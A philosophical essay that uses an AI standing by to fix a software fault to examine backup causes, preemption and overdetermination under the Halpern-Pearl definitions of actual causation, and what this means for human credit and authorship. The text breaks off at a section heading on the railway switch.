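# When an AI Would Have Done It Anyway: Backup Causes and Human Authorship

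## The standby case and three meanings of authorship

A standby AI will bring about an outcome if a person does not, and otherwise leaves it to her. This arrangement raises the problem of backup causes, an old one in the philosophy of causation. With a reliable backup in place, the outcome no longer depends on what the person does, yet when she acts, her act causes the outcome while the backup stays idle. Philosophers, and later computer scientists, have argued about such cases since the 1970s, usually with examples about assassins and rock-throwers rather than software.

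Suppose an engineer has to fix a fault in a program before its release at noon. Her company has set up an AI to inspect the program a few minutes before noon. If the fault is still there, the AI repairs it in time; otherwise it does nothing. Suppose too, for simplicity, that the AI never fails. The engineer repairs the fault at eleven, and the release works at noon. It would also have worked if she had left the fault alone. In what sense, then, is the working release hers?

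Fixing faults tends to make releases work. That is a general causal claim, like "smoking causes lung cancer", and it remains true even with an AI on standby. The puzzle concerns actual causes, which are events that caused a particular outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of David, whose thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The engineer's case needs a claim of that sort, that this repair caused this release to work.

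### The equations and the but-for test

Four variables are enough to describe the morning. Each is 1 if the statement beside it is true and 0 if it is false.

- H: the engineer fixes the fault.
- A: the AI is armed.
- B: the AI steps in and fixes the fault.
- O: the release works.

Two equations connect them:

B = A and not H

O = H or B

These are structural equations. Unlike equations in school algebra, they work in one direction only, with the values on the right determining the variable on the left. Halpern's example is X = U + Y, which fixes X once U and Y have values but does not imply that Y would become X − U if somebody changed X. Similarly, if a manager forced the AI to step in (B = 1), that would not change whether the engineer had worked at eleven o'clock. The values of H and A depend on factors outside the two equations, which Halpern calls exogenous, such as whether the engineer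 came to work and whether the company switched the AI on.

Because the equations contain no loops, one can solve them in order. On the actual morning, H = 1 and A = 1. "Not H" is therefore false, so B = 0. O = 1 because H alone is enough for it.

To find out what would have happened if something had been different, we remove whatever fixed that variable, put in the new value, leave everything else alone and solve again. Leaving everything else alone means that the past stays as it was up to the moment of the change. We therefore can't reason that if the engineer had not fixed the fault, she must have been ill, and the company would then have postponed the release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory set off the modern debate, called this kind of reasoning backtracking and excluded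 it.

Now for the but-for test, a standard tool of lawyers, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Set H = 0 and keep A = 1. Then B = 1, and O = 1 again. The engineer's repair fails the test. The full set of possibilities looks like this:

| | H | A | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
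| Nobody arms the AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Arming the AI also fails the test, because the release still works with A = 0 and H = 1. The test therefore identifies neither candidate as a cause, although the release would have failed if both had been missing. In the bottom two rows, where the AI is switched off, her repair passes the test. Oddly, then, the same work passes or fails depending on a switch that she may never have heard of.

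### Three versions of the AI

The engineer's AI is idle all morning. In other cases the backup starts working, and philosophers classify cases by how far it gets.

If the AI finds her repair already in place and never starts, the case is one of early preemption. In a close match from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. Although the but-for test fails here, Lewis could still trace causation through a chain of smaller dependences, in which each link depends on the one before it even though the last does not depend on the first. At two minutes to noon, the repaired program is on the server in a form it would not have had without her work at eleven. The AI has already inspected it and stood down, so if the program had vanished then, the release would have failed.

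Suppose instead that the AI has been writing its own fix since half past ten. Hers goes in at eleven. The AI's would have gone in at ten past, but by then there is no fault left to repair. This is late preemption, in which a backup process is already running and fails to produce the outcome only because another process produces it first. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's perfectly aimed rock would have done the same a moment later. Lewis's chain breaks here because, if any step between her repair and the release were removed, the AI's own fix would still have led to the release.

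One way to defend the but-for test is to describe the outcome more finely. With the engineer's patch the program was sound from eleven, and without it the program would have been sound only from ten past, so she made a difference to the timing. Hall reports a reply from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has a computer and a propulsion system and will make sure that the bottle shatters at exactly the time and in exactly the way that it does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. No detail of the shattering depends on her, but Hall still thinks it obvious that she broke the bottle. An AI would be a backup of this kind if it would have installed the engineer's patch, character for character, at the same second.

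The remaining possibility is overdetermination, in which her fix and the AI's arrive at the same moment and each is enough on its own. Halpern models this as a forest fire in which an arsonist's match and lightning arrive together, when either would have burned the forest down. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

The equations capture only some of this. For overdetermination, the equation for B loses its second half and becomes B = A, so B = 1 on the actual morning. But early and late preemption can share the form "A and not H". Halpern's equation for the rocks has this form, since Billy's rock hits the bottle if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The two kinds of preemption differ in what A stands for, which is an AI that is waiting in early preemption and one that is already at work in late preemption.

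Leaving B out of the model would be worse. "H or (A and not H)" is true in exactly the same situations as "H or A", the equation for the forest fire, so a model with only H, A and O cannot distinguish an AI that did nothing from one that fixed the fault alongside her. Whoever builds the model chooses its variables. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl defend this freedom in *Causes and Explanations*, on the ground that people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model better represents the situation. Their formal definitions of actual cause start from models like this one.

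### Production and dependence

Hall thinks these puzzles arise because the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which holds when one event would not have occurred without another. The other is production, which people have in mind when they say that one event helped to generate or bring about another. Few people notice the difference because the two usually go together.

Hall attaches different principles to dependence and production. Dependence can involve absences, as when a release fails because nobody tested it. Production relates only events that actually happen, and it obeys three principles. If one event produces a second, and the second produces a third, then the first also produces the third (transitivity). An unbroken sequence in space and time links a producer to its effect (locality). Whether a process is causal depends only on its own character and the laws of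 nature, not on its surroundings (intrinsicness). Intrinsicness bears most directly on the engineer, because an armed but idle AI is part of the surroundings of her repair, not of the repair itself.

In Hall's terms, preemption is production without dependence. There can also be dependence without production. Suzy, now a bomber pilot, flies to her target while Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy fighter that would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no chain of events connects his shot to the bombing. A similar case in an office might be a colleague who cancels a script that would have overwritten the engineer's repair. The release depends on the colleague, who has contributed nothing to the program.

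Production is harder to define than dependence. Hall offers a method for identifying producers, which he calls speculative. A set of simultaneous events is minimally sufficient for a later event if those events alone, given the laws of nature, would guarantee it and no smaller set drawn from them would. When there is only one such set at each moment, its members are, to a first approximation, the producers, though Hall adds conditions to make the sets at different moments fit together. With an armed AI there are two such sets, her repair and the AI's readiness, so the method gives no direct answer. One then looks for a simpler case to use as a blueprint. In the row where nobody arms the AI, her repair leads to a working release with no rival set, and the same sequence of events occurs on the actual morning. No blueprint fits the AI, because any run in which it secures the release includes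 its stepping in, which did not happen that morning.

Hall leaves open how closely the two sequences must match. He cannot require an exact match, since even Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. The difference could be larger with people. An engineer who knows that an AI is on standby may work more slowly or check less, so her work may not be quite what it would have been without the AI.

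The two-concept view has opponents. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021) argues that causation is production and that dependence is not a causal concept. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, reports that many philosophers have agreed with Hall, but proposes a single underlying causal reality with two levels of talk about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main theories gives a complete reductive analysis, though some help to separate several useful concepts. Hall himself is unsure whether he has found two concepts or two kinds of one thing, and he grants that production seems more central. The dispute matters little for the engineer, because she needs only that the two relations differ, and the antipluralist draft concedes that they do.

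### Productive, counterfactual and moral authorship

A person has *productive authorship* of an outcome if her act actually brought it about. She has *counterfactual authorship* if the outcome would not have come about without her act. She has *moral authorship* if others can rightly praise or blame her for the outcome. Moral authorship depends on facts about her mind as well as causal facts, such as whether she knew what she was doing and did it of her own accord. Philosophers have long disputed whether it also requires that she could have made things turn out otherwise, a debate that goes back to Harry Frankfurt.

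Hall's examples suggest that credit does not simply follow one of the two causal relations. Many people would give Billy part of the credit for the bombing, although he did not help to produce it. If a second escort would have shot down the enemy had Billy missed, Hall still finds some inclination to credit Billy. If the backup is instead a shield that makes Suzy's plane invulnerable, that inclination almost disappears. The two versions have the same pattern of dependence and differ only in the kind of backup.

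Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, describe a similar disagreement about a ball flying towards a window. Suzy catches it, but her friend Sally is standing behind her and would have caught it if Suzy had missed. Many people say that Suzy saved the window; others feel that Sally's presence undermines the claim. If a thick brick wall stood in Sally's place, it would be hard to see what Suzy deserves credit for, since the window was never in danger. A standby AI looks more like Sally if it watches and would have to do the repair itself, and more like the wall if it is an automatic correction built into every release.

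These are cases of prevention, and the engineer's repair was partly that too. She kept a broken program from going out, and she also produced a working one. Which description we use matters for Hall's theory, on which nobody can produce an absence, so O has to stand for an event (the program running at noon) and not for the lack of a failure.

A designer who wants only O = 1 need not care who fixes the fault, because an objective written in terms of O alone would score the row where the engineer fixes it the same as the row where the AI does. Hall describes a person who would care about the difference. A weak player's team is certain to win if he stays on the bench and will probably lose if he insists on playing. If he cares only about the win, he should stay on the bench. If he cares about helping to bring about the win, it is rational for him to play, though Hall adds that it is selfish.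 Many ordinary wants have this form without being selfish. People still enter chess tournaments decades after a computer beat the world champion, and a student working through a proof does not usually want someone to hand her the answer. If the engineer feels this way about her release, an AI that fixes the fault at five past eleven, while she is still working on it, gives her a working program but takes away her chance to fix it herself, which is what she wanted.

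## How the Halpern–Pearl definitions judge the human's act

An engineer who wants to fix the fault herself succeeds only if her repair is an actual cause of the working release. When the AI is armed, the but-for test cannot show that it is. Halpern and Pearl keep the test but apply it in an altered situation, where the backup no longer masks the effect of her act. Halpern calls such a situation a *witness*. An obvious candidate is one in which nobody arms the AI that morning, so the release works if she repairs the fault and fails if she does not.

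Deciding which alterations to permit is difficult. If every alteration were allowed, the idle AI would also be a cause, because the release depends entirely on it when the engineer is absent. Halpern and Pearl published one set of restrictions in 2001 and a tighter set in 2005, and Halpern replaced both with a simpler rule in 2015. Under all three versions, the engineer is a cause and the idle AI is not. They reach that result for different reasons, however, and small changes to the case or the model can make them disagree.

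### The conditions

Here X = x is the candidate cause (say, H = 1) and φ is the outcome (say, O = 1). Given a model and background facts, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: in some permitted situation, φ would have been false if X had had a different value.
- AC3: X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

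AC1 rules out the AI's stepping in as a cause, because the AI did not step in. The only event on the AI's side that could be a cause is its being armed, A = 1. AC3 matters because a candidate cause can combine several events. Halpern points out that if a dropped cigarette causes a fire, then without AC3, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. When a cause does consist of several events, each of them is *part of a cause*.

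The three versions differ only in AC2. In Halpern's notation, [Y ← y] φ means that φ would be true if someone set Y to y and left the other equations unchanged.

In the original 2001 version, the modeller first divides the variables into two groups, Z and W. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) explains that Z contains the variables on the causal path from X to the outcome, and W contains those not on that path. AC2 then has two parts.

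- AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ, for some values x′ and w.
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.

Part (a) applies the but-for test in an altered situation, where the values w may be ones that never occurred. Part (b) limits the choice of w by requiring that the outcome occur when we restore the candidate cause and keep the alteration. The outcome must still occur if we also return any of the variables on the path to their actual values.

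The updated version of 2005 keeps (a) and strengthens (b).

- AC2(bᵘ): [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The revised definition requires the outcome to return even if we make only some of the alterations. Mark Hopkins and Pearl had found a case that made this change necessary. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads, the second never fires, and the third kills the prisoner. The original definition counts the first man's loading as a cause of the death.

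The same thing can happen with a half-built backup. Suppose a colleague has written a spare patch, P = 1, which an automatic installer would put in if someone switched it on. Nobody does, so I = 0, and the engineer repairs the fault, H = 1. The equation is O = H or (P and I). If the installer were on and the engineer idle, the release would succeed with the patch and fail without it. The original definition therefore counts the patch as a cause, even though it was never installed. The updated definition also tests the case where the engineer is idle and the installer stays off. The release then fails despite the patch, so the patch is not a cause.

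The modified version of 2015 has only one part.

- AC2(aᵐ): [X ← x′, W ← w*] not φ, for some value x′ and some set W of variables, where w* stands for their actual values.

We may hold variables fixed only at their actual values. There is no part (b), because it would hold automatically. If we restore X to its actual value while everything in W stays at its actual value, we are back in the actual situation, where φ is true. Halpern introduced the restriction to actual values because people who blame Suzy and not Billy for breaking the bottle point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit it and his did not.

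He also wanted to get rid of some odd results. In one example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the older definitions, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if a third candidate is added who gets no votes. This is because those definitions let us suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the two had then also voted for the third candidate, there would have been a tie, so that person's actual vote counts as a cause of the victory. The modified definition doesn't let us suppose that those eight supporters voted differently, so the two are still not causes.

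Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, since W can be empty. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, though the reverse does not hold.

### Suzy and Billy

The rocks are the standard test. In the simplest model, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws, and the two are interchangeable, so no definition that works from the equations could prefer one to the other. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock's hitting the bottle. The equations, in words, are these:

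Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle. Under the modified definition, we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, 0, and take away Suzy's throw. Then no rock hits the bottle and it survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits whatever else we freeze, so his throw is not a cause.

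### The AI that never starts

The engineer's model already has a variable, B, that corresponds to "Billy's rock hits". On the actual morning, B is 0, while H, A and O are all 1. The equations are B = A and not H, and O = H or B.

We first test her repair, H = 1. If we change H to 0 and freeze nothing, or only A, the release still works. But if we change H to 0 and freeze B at 0, the release fails, because neither she nor the AI has fixed the fault. H = 1 therefore meets AC2(aᵐ) and is a cause.

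The AI's being armed (A = 1) is neither a cause nor part of one. If we change A to 0, the release still works because of her repair, whatever we freeze. Changing H and A together makes the release fail, but so does changing H alone once we freeze B, so AC3 rules out the larger combination.

By Halpern's second result, the engineer's repair must also be a cause under the older definitions. The AI needs a separate check, which one of Halpern's own examples provides. In a variant of the forest fire, he adds a single variable for "the match is dropped and there is no lightning". The resulting equations are the same as those for the engineer's case, with the lightning in her place and the match in the AI's. Under all three definitions, the lightning is a cause and the match is not, so the same holds for the engineer and the AI.

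They agree about the engineer, but they need not use the same witness. Under the older definitions we can set A to 0 and imagine that nobody armed the AI, which is a perfectly ordinary morning. Under the modified definition A has to stay at 1, so every witness must include B frozen at 0. That is a morning on which the fault is still there, the AI is armed, and the AI does nothing. A fully reliable AI never behaves like that. The simplest of the three definitions makes the engineer a cause only by way of a breakdown that her company has, by assumption, excluded. (Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock would discard a witness if it is less normal than what actually happened.)

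The model also has to include B. Without it, the equation is O = H or A. If we hold A at 1 and change H to 0, the release still works, so her repair is no longer a cause under the modified definition. Only the combination of her repair and the AI's being armed is a cause, which makes her repair just one part of it, on a par with the arming of an AI that did nothing all morning. The older definitions still count her repair as a full cause, but they also count the idle AI's being armed as one.

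Both answers are wrong because the model is flawed. Halpern concludes from the rock-throwing example that showing one event preempted another requires a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. He compares this to evidence in court, where a lawyer shows that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and the other's did not by showing that the bullet entered from the left. In the engineer's case, the evidence would be the change log, which has her name on the repair and no entry for the AI.

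Some variables that separate the two would be unacceptable. Halpern considers giving the bottle three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's. He thinks this borders on cheating, because the modeller must already know the actual cause to assign the value. B avoids this problem, because one can find out whether the AI changed the program without first deciding who caused the release to work.

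### The morning she does nothing

If the engineer stays in bed (H = 0), the AI steps in and the release works. The AI's being armed and its stepping in are now both but-for causes of the working release. Her staying in bed is a but-for cause of the AI's stepping in, but it is not a cause of the working release, because the release would also have worked if she had got up and repaired the fault, whatever else one held fixed. A person therefore cannot claim credit for the AI's fix by having left the fault for it.

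Causation under these definitions is not transitive, meaning that A can be a cause of B, and B a cause of C, without A being a cause of C. Halpern gives a hospital example with a backup. Billy has a serious but nonfatal disease. Monday's doctor treats him, and Tuesday's doctor would have done so otherwise. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal. Monday's treatment is a cause of Tuesday's doctor not treating Billy, which is a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of his being alive, since without it he would have been ill for a day longer and then recovered. Production, in Hall's sense, is transitive, so it is not quite the same as actual causation in Halpern's sense, even though both accounts pick out the engineer.

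The result for the engineer also fits a stricter principle, which Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens propose and call asymmetry. It holds that if doing something is a cause of an outcome, then not doing it should not have been a cause of the same outcome. Dyrkolbotn (2017), who describes the principle in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, rejects it as too strong, and a well-known railway switch example violates it. The engineer's case satisfies it because her repair is a cause of the working release and her inaction would not have been one.

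### The AI that finishes second

In late preemption, A = 1 means that the AI is already writing its own fix, which it would have applied ten minutes after the engineer applied hers. HL means that her fix lands, and AL means that the AI's fix lands. A fix lands only if the program still has the fault when the fix is applied.

HL = H

AL = A and not HL

O = HL or AL

These equations are the same as those for the rocks, with the variables renamed. On the actual morning, HL = 1 and AL = 0. If we hold AL at 0 and change H to 0, no fix lands and the release fails, so her work is a cause under the modified definition, and therefore under the other two. If we instead change A to 0, her fix still lands, so the AI's work is not a cause. AC3 also prevents it from being part of one, as it did when the AI was idle.

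Under the original definition, it is harder to exclude the AI. Suppose we argue for the AI as we might for the engineer, by imagining that the other party did no work. We put H in W and set it to 0. If the AI also does nothing, the release fails, so AC2(a) is satisfied. If AC2(a) were the whole test, the AI's work would be a cause of the working release even though none of its code reached the program.

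AC2(b) closes this gap. With H at 0 and the AI at work, the AI's fix lands and the release works, so the outcome returns at first. But the outcome must still hold when any variable on the path is restored to its actual value. The AI's fix did not land on the actual morning, so AL can be set back to 0. The release then fails, because the AI's work could have led to a working release only through its fix landing.

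A modeller can't avoid this result by moving AL off the path and into W. AL would then have to be 0 to satisfy AC2(a), because otherwise the release would work anyway. It would still be 0 in AC2(b), so the release would fail there too. The same argument applies to the idle AI, with B in place of AL. Her own work still counts as a cause after the restoration, because her fix actually landed.

Halpern argues that the background facts can determine whose fix lands first, so the equation for AL need not assume that the engineer's does, as it may seem to. A model can include an exogenous factor that determines who is faster, and on a morning when the AI is faster, its fix lands and hers does not. Halpern and Pearl also worked through a version of the rocks example with *time-indexed variables*, using a separate variable for whether the bottle has shattered by each moment, and nothing essential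 changed.

In such a model, the engineer's work is a but-for cause of the program being sound at 11:05, but not of it being sound at noon. Counting her work as a cause of the release itself therefore still requires the frozen variable.

### Two fixes at the same moment

In overdetermination, where B = A, the equation for O reduces to H or A. Under the original and updated definitions, each fix is a cause. The engineer's fix counts because the release depends on it if we suppose the AI's fix absent. AC2(b) does not rule out the AI's fix this time, because the fact we may restore about its path is now B = 1, which means that its fix went in.

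The modified definition allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, so we cannot test the human's fix, H, by supposing that the AI's fix, A, is absent. Whichever variables we hold fixed, changing H alone leaves the release working, and so does changing A alone. The release fails only if both change, so the pair is the cause and each fix is part of it.

Counting her fix as only part of a cause looks like a demotion for an engineer who did the whole job. Halpern sees arguments on both sides. The older definitions have the advantage of counting each event as a cause outright, while the modified one distinguishes a case where either event is enough from a case where both are necessary. If the release had required both her fix and the AI's, each would have been a but-for cause, so the older definitions would give the same list of causes as they do when either fix is enough.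 Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. On that reading, the demotion is mostly a matter of labels, and she is still one of the things the working release came from.

But the label is not stable. Following a suggestion from a reviewer, Halpern shows how to turn a part of a cause back into a cause. Add three variables for the way in which the outcome came about:

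Only hers = H and not A

Only the AI's = A and not H

Both = H and A

Suppose the release works if any of the three variables ("both", "only hers" and "only the AI's") is 1. On the actual morning, "both" is 1 and the others are 0. If we hold "only the AI's" at 0 and change H to 0, "both" becomes 0, "only hers" stays 0, and the release fails. Her fix is therefore a cause in its own right, and a parallel argument works for the AI's fix.

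Halpern defends this as a feature of the definition. Someone who puts these variables into a model evidently cares how the outcome came about, and without her fix it would have come about differently. The variables could also stand for a difference in the result. A forest might burn more fiercely with two sources of fire, and a program with two overlapping patches might be harder to maintain.

His last variation is more troubling. It keeps only one of the three variables, "only the AI's", and the release works if the engineer fixes the fault or if that variable is 1. He recommends this for someone who cares only whether the first event was a cause. The engineer's fix is now the sole cause, and the AI's fix is not even part of a cause, although it was just as good and went in at the same instant.

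These equations are the same as those for the standby AI. The frozen variable is 0 in the standby case because the AI did nothing, and 0 in the tie because the AI and the engineer both acted. The definitions use only values and equations, which are identical in the two cases, so they can't distinguish them. The engineer in the same tie can therefore count as part of a cause, one of two causes, or the only cause. A company that wanted its staff to count as the author of everything could achieve this by choosing what to record.

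I don't conclude from this that the verdict on the standby case is arbitrary. B records a fact about the AI that an outsider can check, and leaving it out omits information that everybody has. The variable "only the AI's", taken alone, doesn't show that an AI fix went in. But the example does show that we can't determine authorship from the equations without asking what each variable stands for.

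### Does preemption need proof?

Halpern grants that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he tests his own against examples. Dyrkolbotn prefers to test definitions against principles. He proposes a *principle of presumption*, "preemption requires proof", which bears directly on backups. Under this principle, we should count something that looks like a cause as one unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it.

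He defines two more terms to make the principle precise. A *putative cause* is an event that would pass the but-for test if some of the recognised causes had been different, with other variables held at their actual values where necessary. A *preempted cause* is a putative cause that the theory in question does not recognise as a cause. The principle requires that, in every situation where a preempted cause would pass the but-for test, some variable that is not a cause has a value different from its actual one. That variable is the evidence that the preempted cause was blocked. It must not be a cause, because otherwise each of two overdetermining causes could be used as evidence that the other was blocked.

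The armed AI meets this condition. It is a putative cause, since the release would depend on it if the engineer did nothing. But B would then be 1, and on the actual morning it was 0. Because B is not a cause of the working release, it can serve as proof that the AI contributed nothing. If the model omits B, that proof is missing, and Dyrkolbotn's principle requires counting the AI as a cause. A company that keeps no record of what its AI did would have no grounds for excluding the AI.

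His objection to the modified definition uses a different kind of case. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Each could have given nothing, and Julie could also have given half. Julie's dose is a but-for cause. Jane's is a putative cause, because Bob's death would depend on it if Julie had given only half. But under the modified definition, Jane's dose is neither a cause nor part of one. Changing Julie's dose to nothing is enough by itself to save Bob, so AC3 rules out any combination that includes Jane's. The model has no variable recording that anything blocked Jane's poison.

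Whether Jane is part of a cause also depends on what Julie could have done. If Julie's only options had been a half dose and a whole one, changing Julie's dose alone could not have saved Bob, and Jane would have been part of a cause. Jane would also be part of a cause if Julie were replaced by two people who each gave 99 per cent of a lethal dose, even though Jane's share of the poison would then be smaller.

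An AI that helps rather than waits could end up in Jane's position. Suppose the fault is a full disk and the release needs ten gigabytes free. The engineer frees ten and the AI frees five. If she could have chosen to free none, she is a cause and the AI is not. If her job required her to free at least five, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are, even though the AI did the same work in both cases.

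The older definitions count Jane as a cause in the first example, but Dyrkolbotn's second example is a problem for the updated one. Jane poisons Bob, while June and Julie each give him an antidote. One antidote would have saved him, but two together act like a dose of poison, and he dies. His death depends on Jane only if we remove both antidotes. AC2(bᵘ) requires that he still die if we remove only one, but then he lives. The updated definition therefore does not count Jane as a cause, even though she gave him a lethal dose. The original definition correctly counts her as one, but Dyrkolbotn, citing Hopkins and Pearl, considers it too liberal to accept.

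Halpern partly answered the case of Jane and Julie in advance, in a 2015 paper that discusses a case with the same structure. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause. Halpern says the right answer is unclear, though the law would typically count the second company as a contributor. He suggests using degrees of blame, which depend partly on what each company knew about the other's dumping.

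That answer about blame does not really meet the objection, because Dyrkolbotn is asking about contribution. Jane's poison was in Bob's body whatever she believed about Julie. The river example, however, shows that the older two definitions are also sensitive to unused options. Under them, the second company is a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing.

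Dyrkolbotn's objection does not change the verdict that the engineer is a cause and the idle standby AI is not, but it gives a better reason for ruling out the AI. He dislikes the usual explanation of why Billy is not a cause because it relies on a situation that the model makes impossible, in which Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his perfectly accurate rock misses. He would say instead that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, which is evidence that Billy did not help to break it. We can rule out the idle AI for the same reason, without imagining a breakdown. Showing that the engineer is a cause still requires freezing B, which Dyrkolbotn's own framework permits and uses.

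### Applying the modified definition to larger models

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) builds on the modified definition. Its running example is a bank that checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and is refused a loan. The but-for test identifies neither her gender nor her credit as the cause. If she had been a man with bad credit, she would have failed the check, and if she had been a woman with good credit, the bank would still have rejected her without checking.

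Written as equations for the refusal, the case looks familiar:

Failed check = bad credit and not a woman

Refused = a woman or failed check

Alice's gender corresponds to the engineer's repair, and her bad credit to the armed AI. If we hold "failed check" at its actual value of 0 and make Alice a man, the bank grants the loan. Improving her credit doesn't change the refusal, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. So her gender is a cause of the refusal and her credit is not, which is what most people would say about a credit score that nobody looked at. Urbaniak and colleagues contrast this result with SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP tends to split responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit.

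The bank example also makes the frozen witness seem less strange. A man with bad credit who does not fail the check is as impossible under the bank's rules as an armed AI that ignores a fault, yet few readers will feel that this impossibility weakens the case against the bank.

Finding the witness is the hard part. For the engineer there are only four sets to try: freeze nothing, A, B, or both. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under his definition is NP-complete, which means that a proposed witness is quick to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is fast in every case. In the 2026 experiments, exact search on inexpensive hardware exceeded its one-hour limit at 17 variables.

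Urbaniak and colleagues sample many sets of variables to freeze, rather than searching for one witness, and score each candidate by how strongly the outcome depends on it on average across those sets. They prove that, under stated conditions, keeping the candidates with a positive score and discarding any that contain a smaller positive-scoring candidate recovers Halpern's causes. Their sampler could handle up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 variables it still identified the right cause 85 per cent of the time.

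They also tested it on preemption, with a variable that a gate either blocks or lets through. The variable scored 0.11 above an irrelevant one when the gate blocked it, within the 0.15 they allow for sampling noise, and 0.25 above when the gate was open. They report that all ten checks came out as expected, but two others had failed and became diagnostics. One of these directly compared the variable's scores with the gate open and shut, and the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So the evidence that sampling can tell a blocked backup from a live one is encouraging but thin. They also deliberately depart from Halpern by giving a preempted cause a small share of the responsibility where a block might have failed.

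The engineer's mornings are simple enough to work out by hand. The model in the table uses the variable B for the waiting AI, the variables HL and AL for the AI already at work, and no mechanism variables for the tie.

| Case | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI waits and never starts (early preemption) | Her repair is a cause and the armed AI is not. Possible witness: nobody arms the AI. | Same verdict, same witness | Same verdict. Witness: the armed AI does nothing about the fault. |
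| The AI is at work and finishes second (late preemption) | Her work is a cause and the AI's is not. Possible witness: the AI does no work. | Same verdict, same witness | Same verdict. Witness: the AI works but its fix does not land. |
| Both fixes go in together (overdetermination) | Each fix is a cause. | Each fix is a cause. | Only the pair is a cause, and each fix is part of it. |

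## Whether the reliability of the backup matters to causation

None of these verdicts depends on how reliable the backup is. The equation "B = A and not H" is the same for an AI that has never missed a fault and for one that happens to be working this morning. But people who would give someone credit when her backup is fallible often hesitate when the backup cannot fail. Philosophers have argued over whether that hesitation is right, mostly using examples about ball games.

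### The fielder and the wall

In *Redundant Causation* (1995), the philosopher Michael McDermott imagines catching a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the ball from hitting the window? Nearly everyone, he reports, first says no, because the ball would not have hit the window anyway. McDermott then points out that he and the wall together kept the window safe, and asks which of them did it. Most people then change their minds and say it must have been the catch, because the ball never reached the wall.

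In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), John Collins replaces the wall with a second fielder, as in the case of Suzy and Sally. He thinks that the first fielder's catch did protect the window in this version, and that "no" was the right answer when the backup was a wall. He argues that a fielder could easily miss the ball, whereas it is far-fetched that the ball would get past a solid wall.

The equations cannot explain the difference. Let C stand for the catch, G for whatever is behind the catcher, and S for its stopping the ball:

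S = G and not C

Window survives = C or S

This model is the engineer's with different variable names, and it is the same for the fielder and the wall. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions therefore count the catch as a cause in both cases. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism, because any definition based only on patterns of dependence must treat two cases with the same pattern alike, even where different judgements seem right. They also describe a problem of disagreement. A neighbour fails to water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot, dry weather, and the flowers die. Their death depends on both the weather and the neighbour, but some philosophers count only the weather as a cause and others count the neighbour too, even though they agree on all the equations.

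The fielder and the wall differ in more than reliability. A wall stops the ball just by being there, while a fielder has to do something. We can separate these differences by comparing a fielder who has never dropped a catch with a wall so loose that one ball in five goes through it. If Collins is right, the perfect fielder should take credit away from the first catcher and the loose wall should not. A near-perfect AI is like the perfect fielder, since it is as dependable as a wall but would have to do the repair itself.

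Let r be the probability that the AI would fix the fault if the engineer did not. By Collins's reasoning, the engineer keeps the credit if r is 0.8 but may lose it if r is 0.9999. The answer to McDermott's second question is the same at every value of r, because the AI did nothing that morning. It is also unclear which possibility has to be far-fetched. An armed AI that ignores a fault may be almost unthinkable, but an AI that nobody switched on is easy to imagine, and a brick wall that nobody built is perhaps somewhere in between.

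### The railway switch

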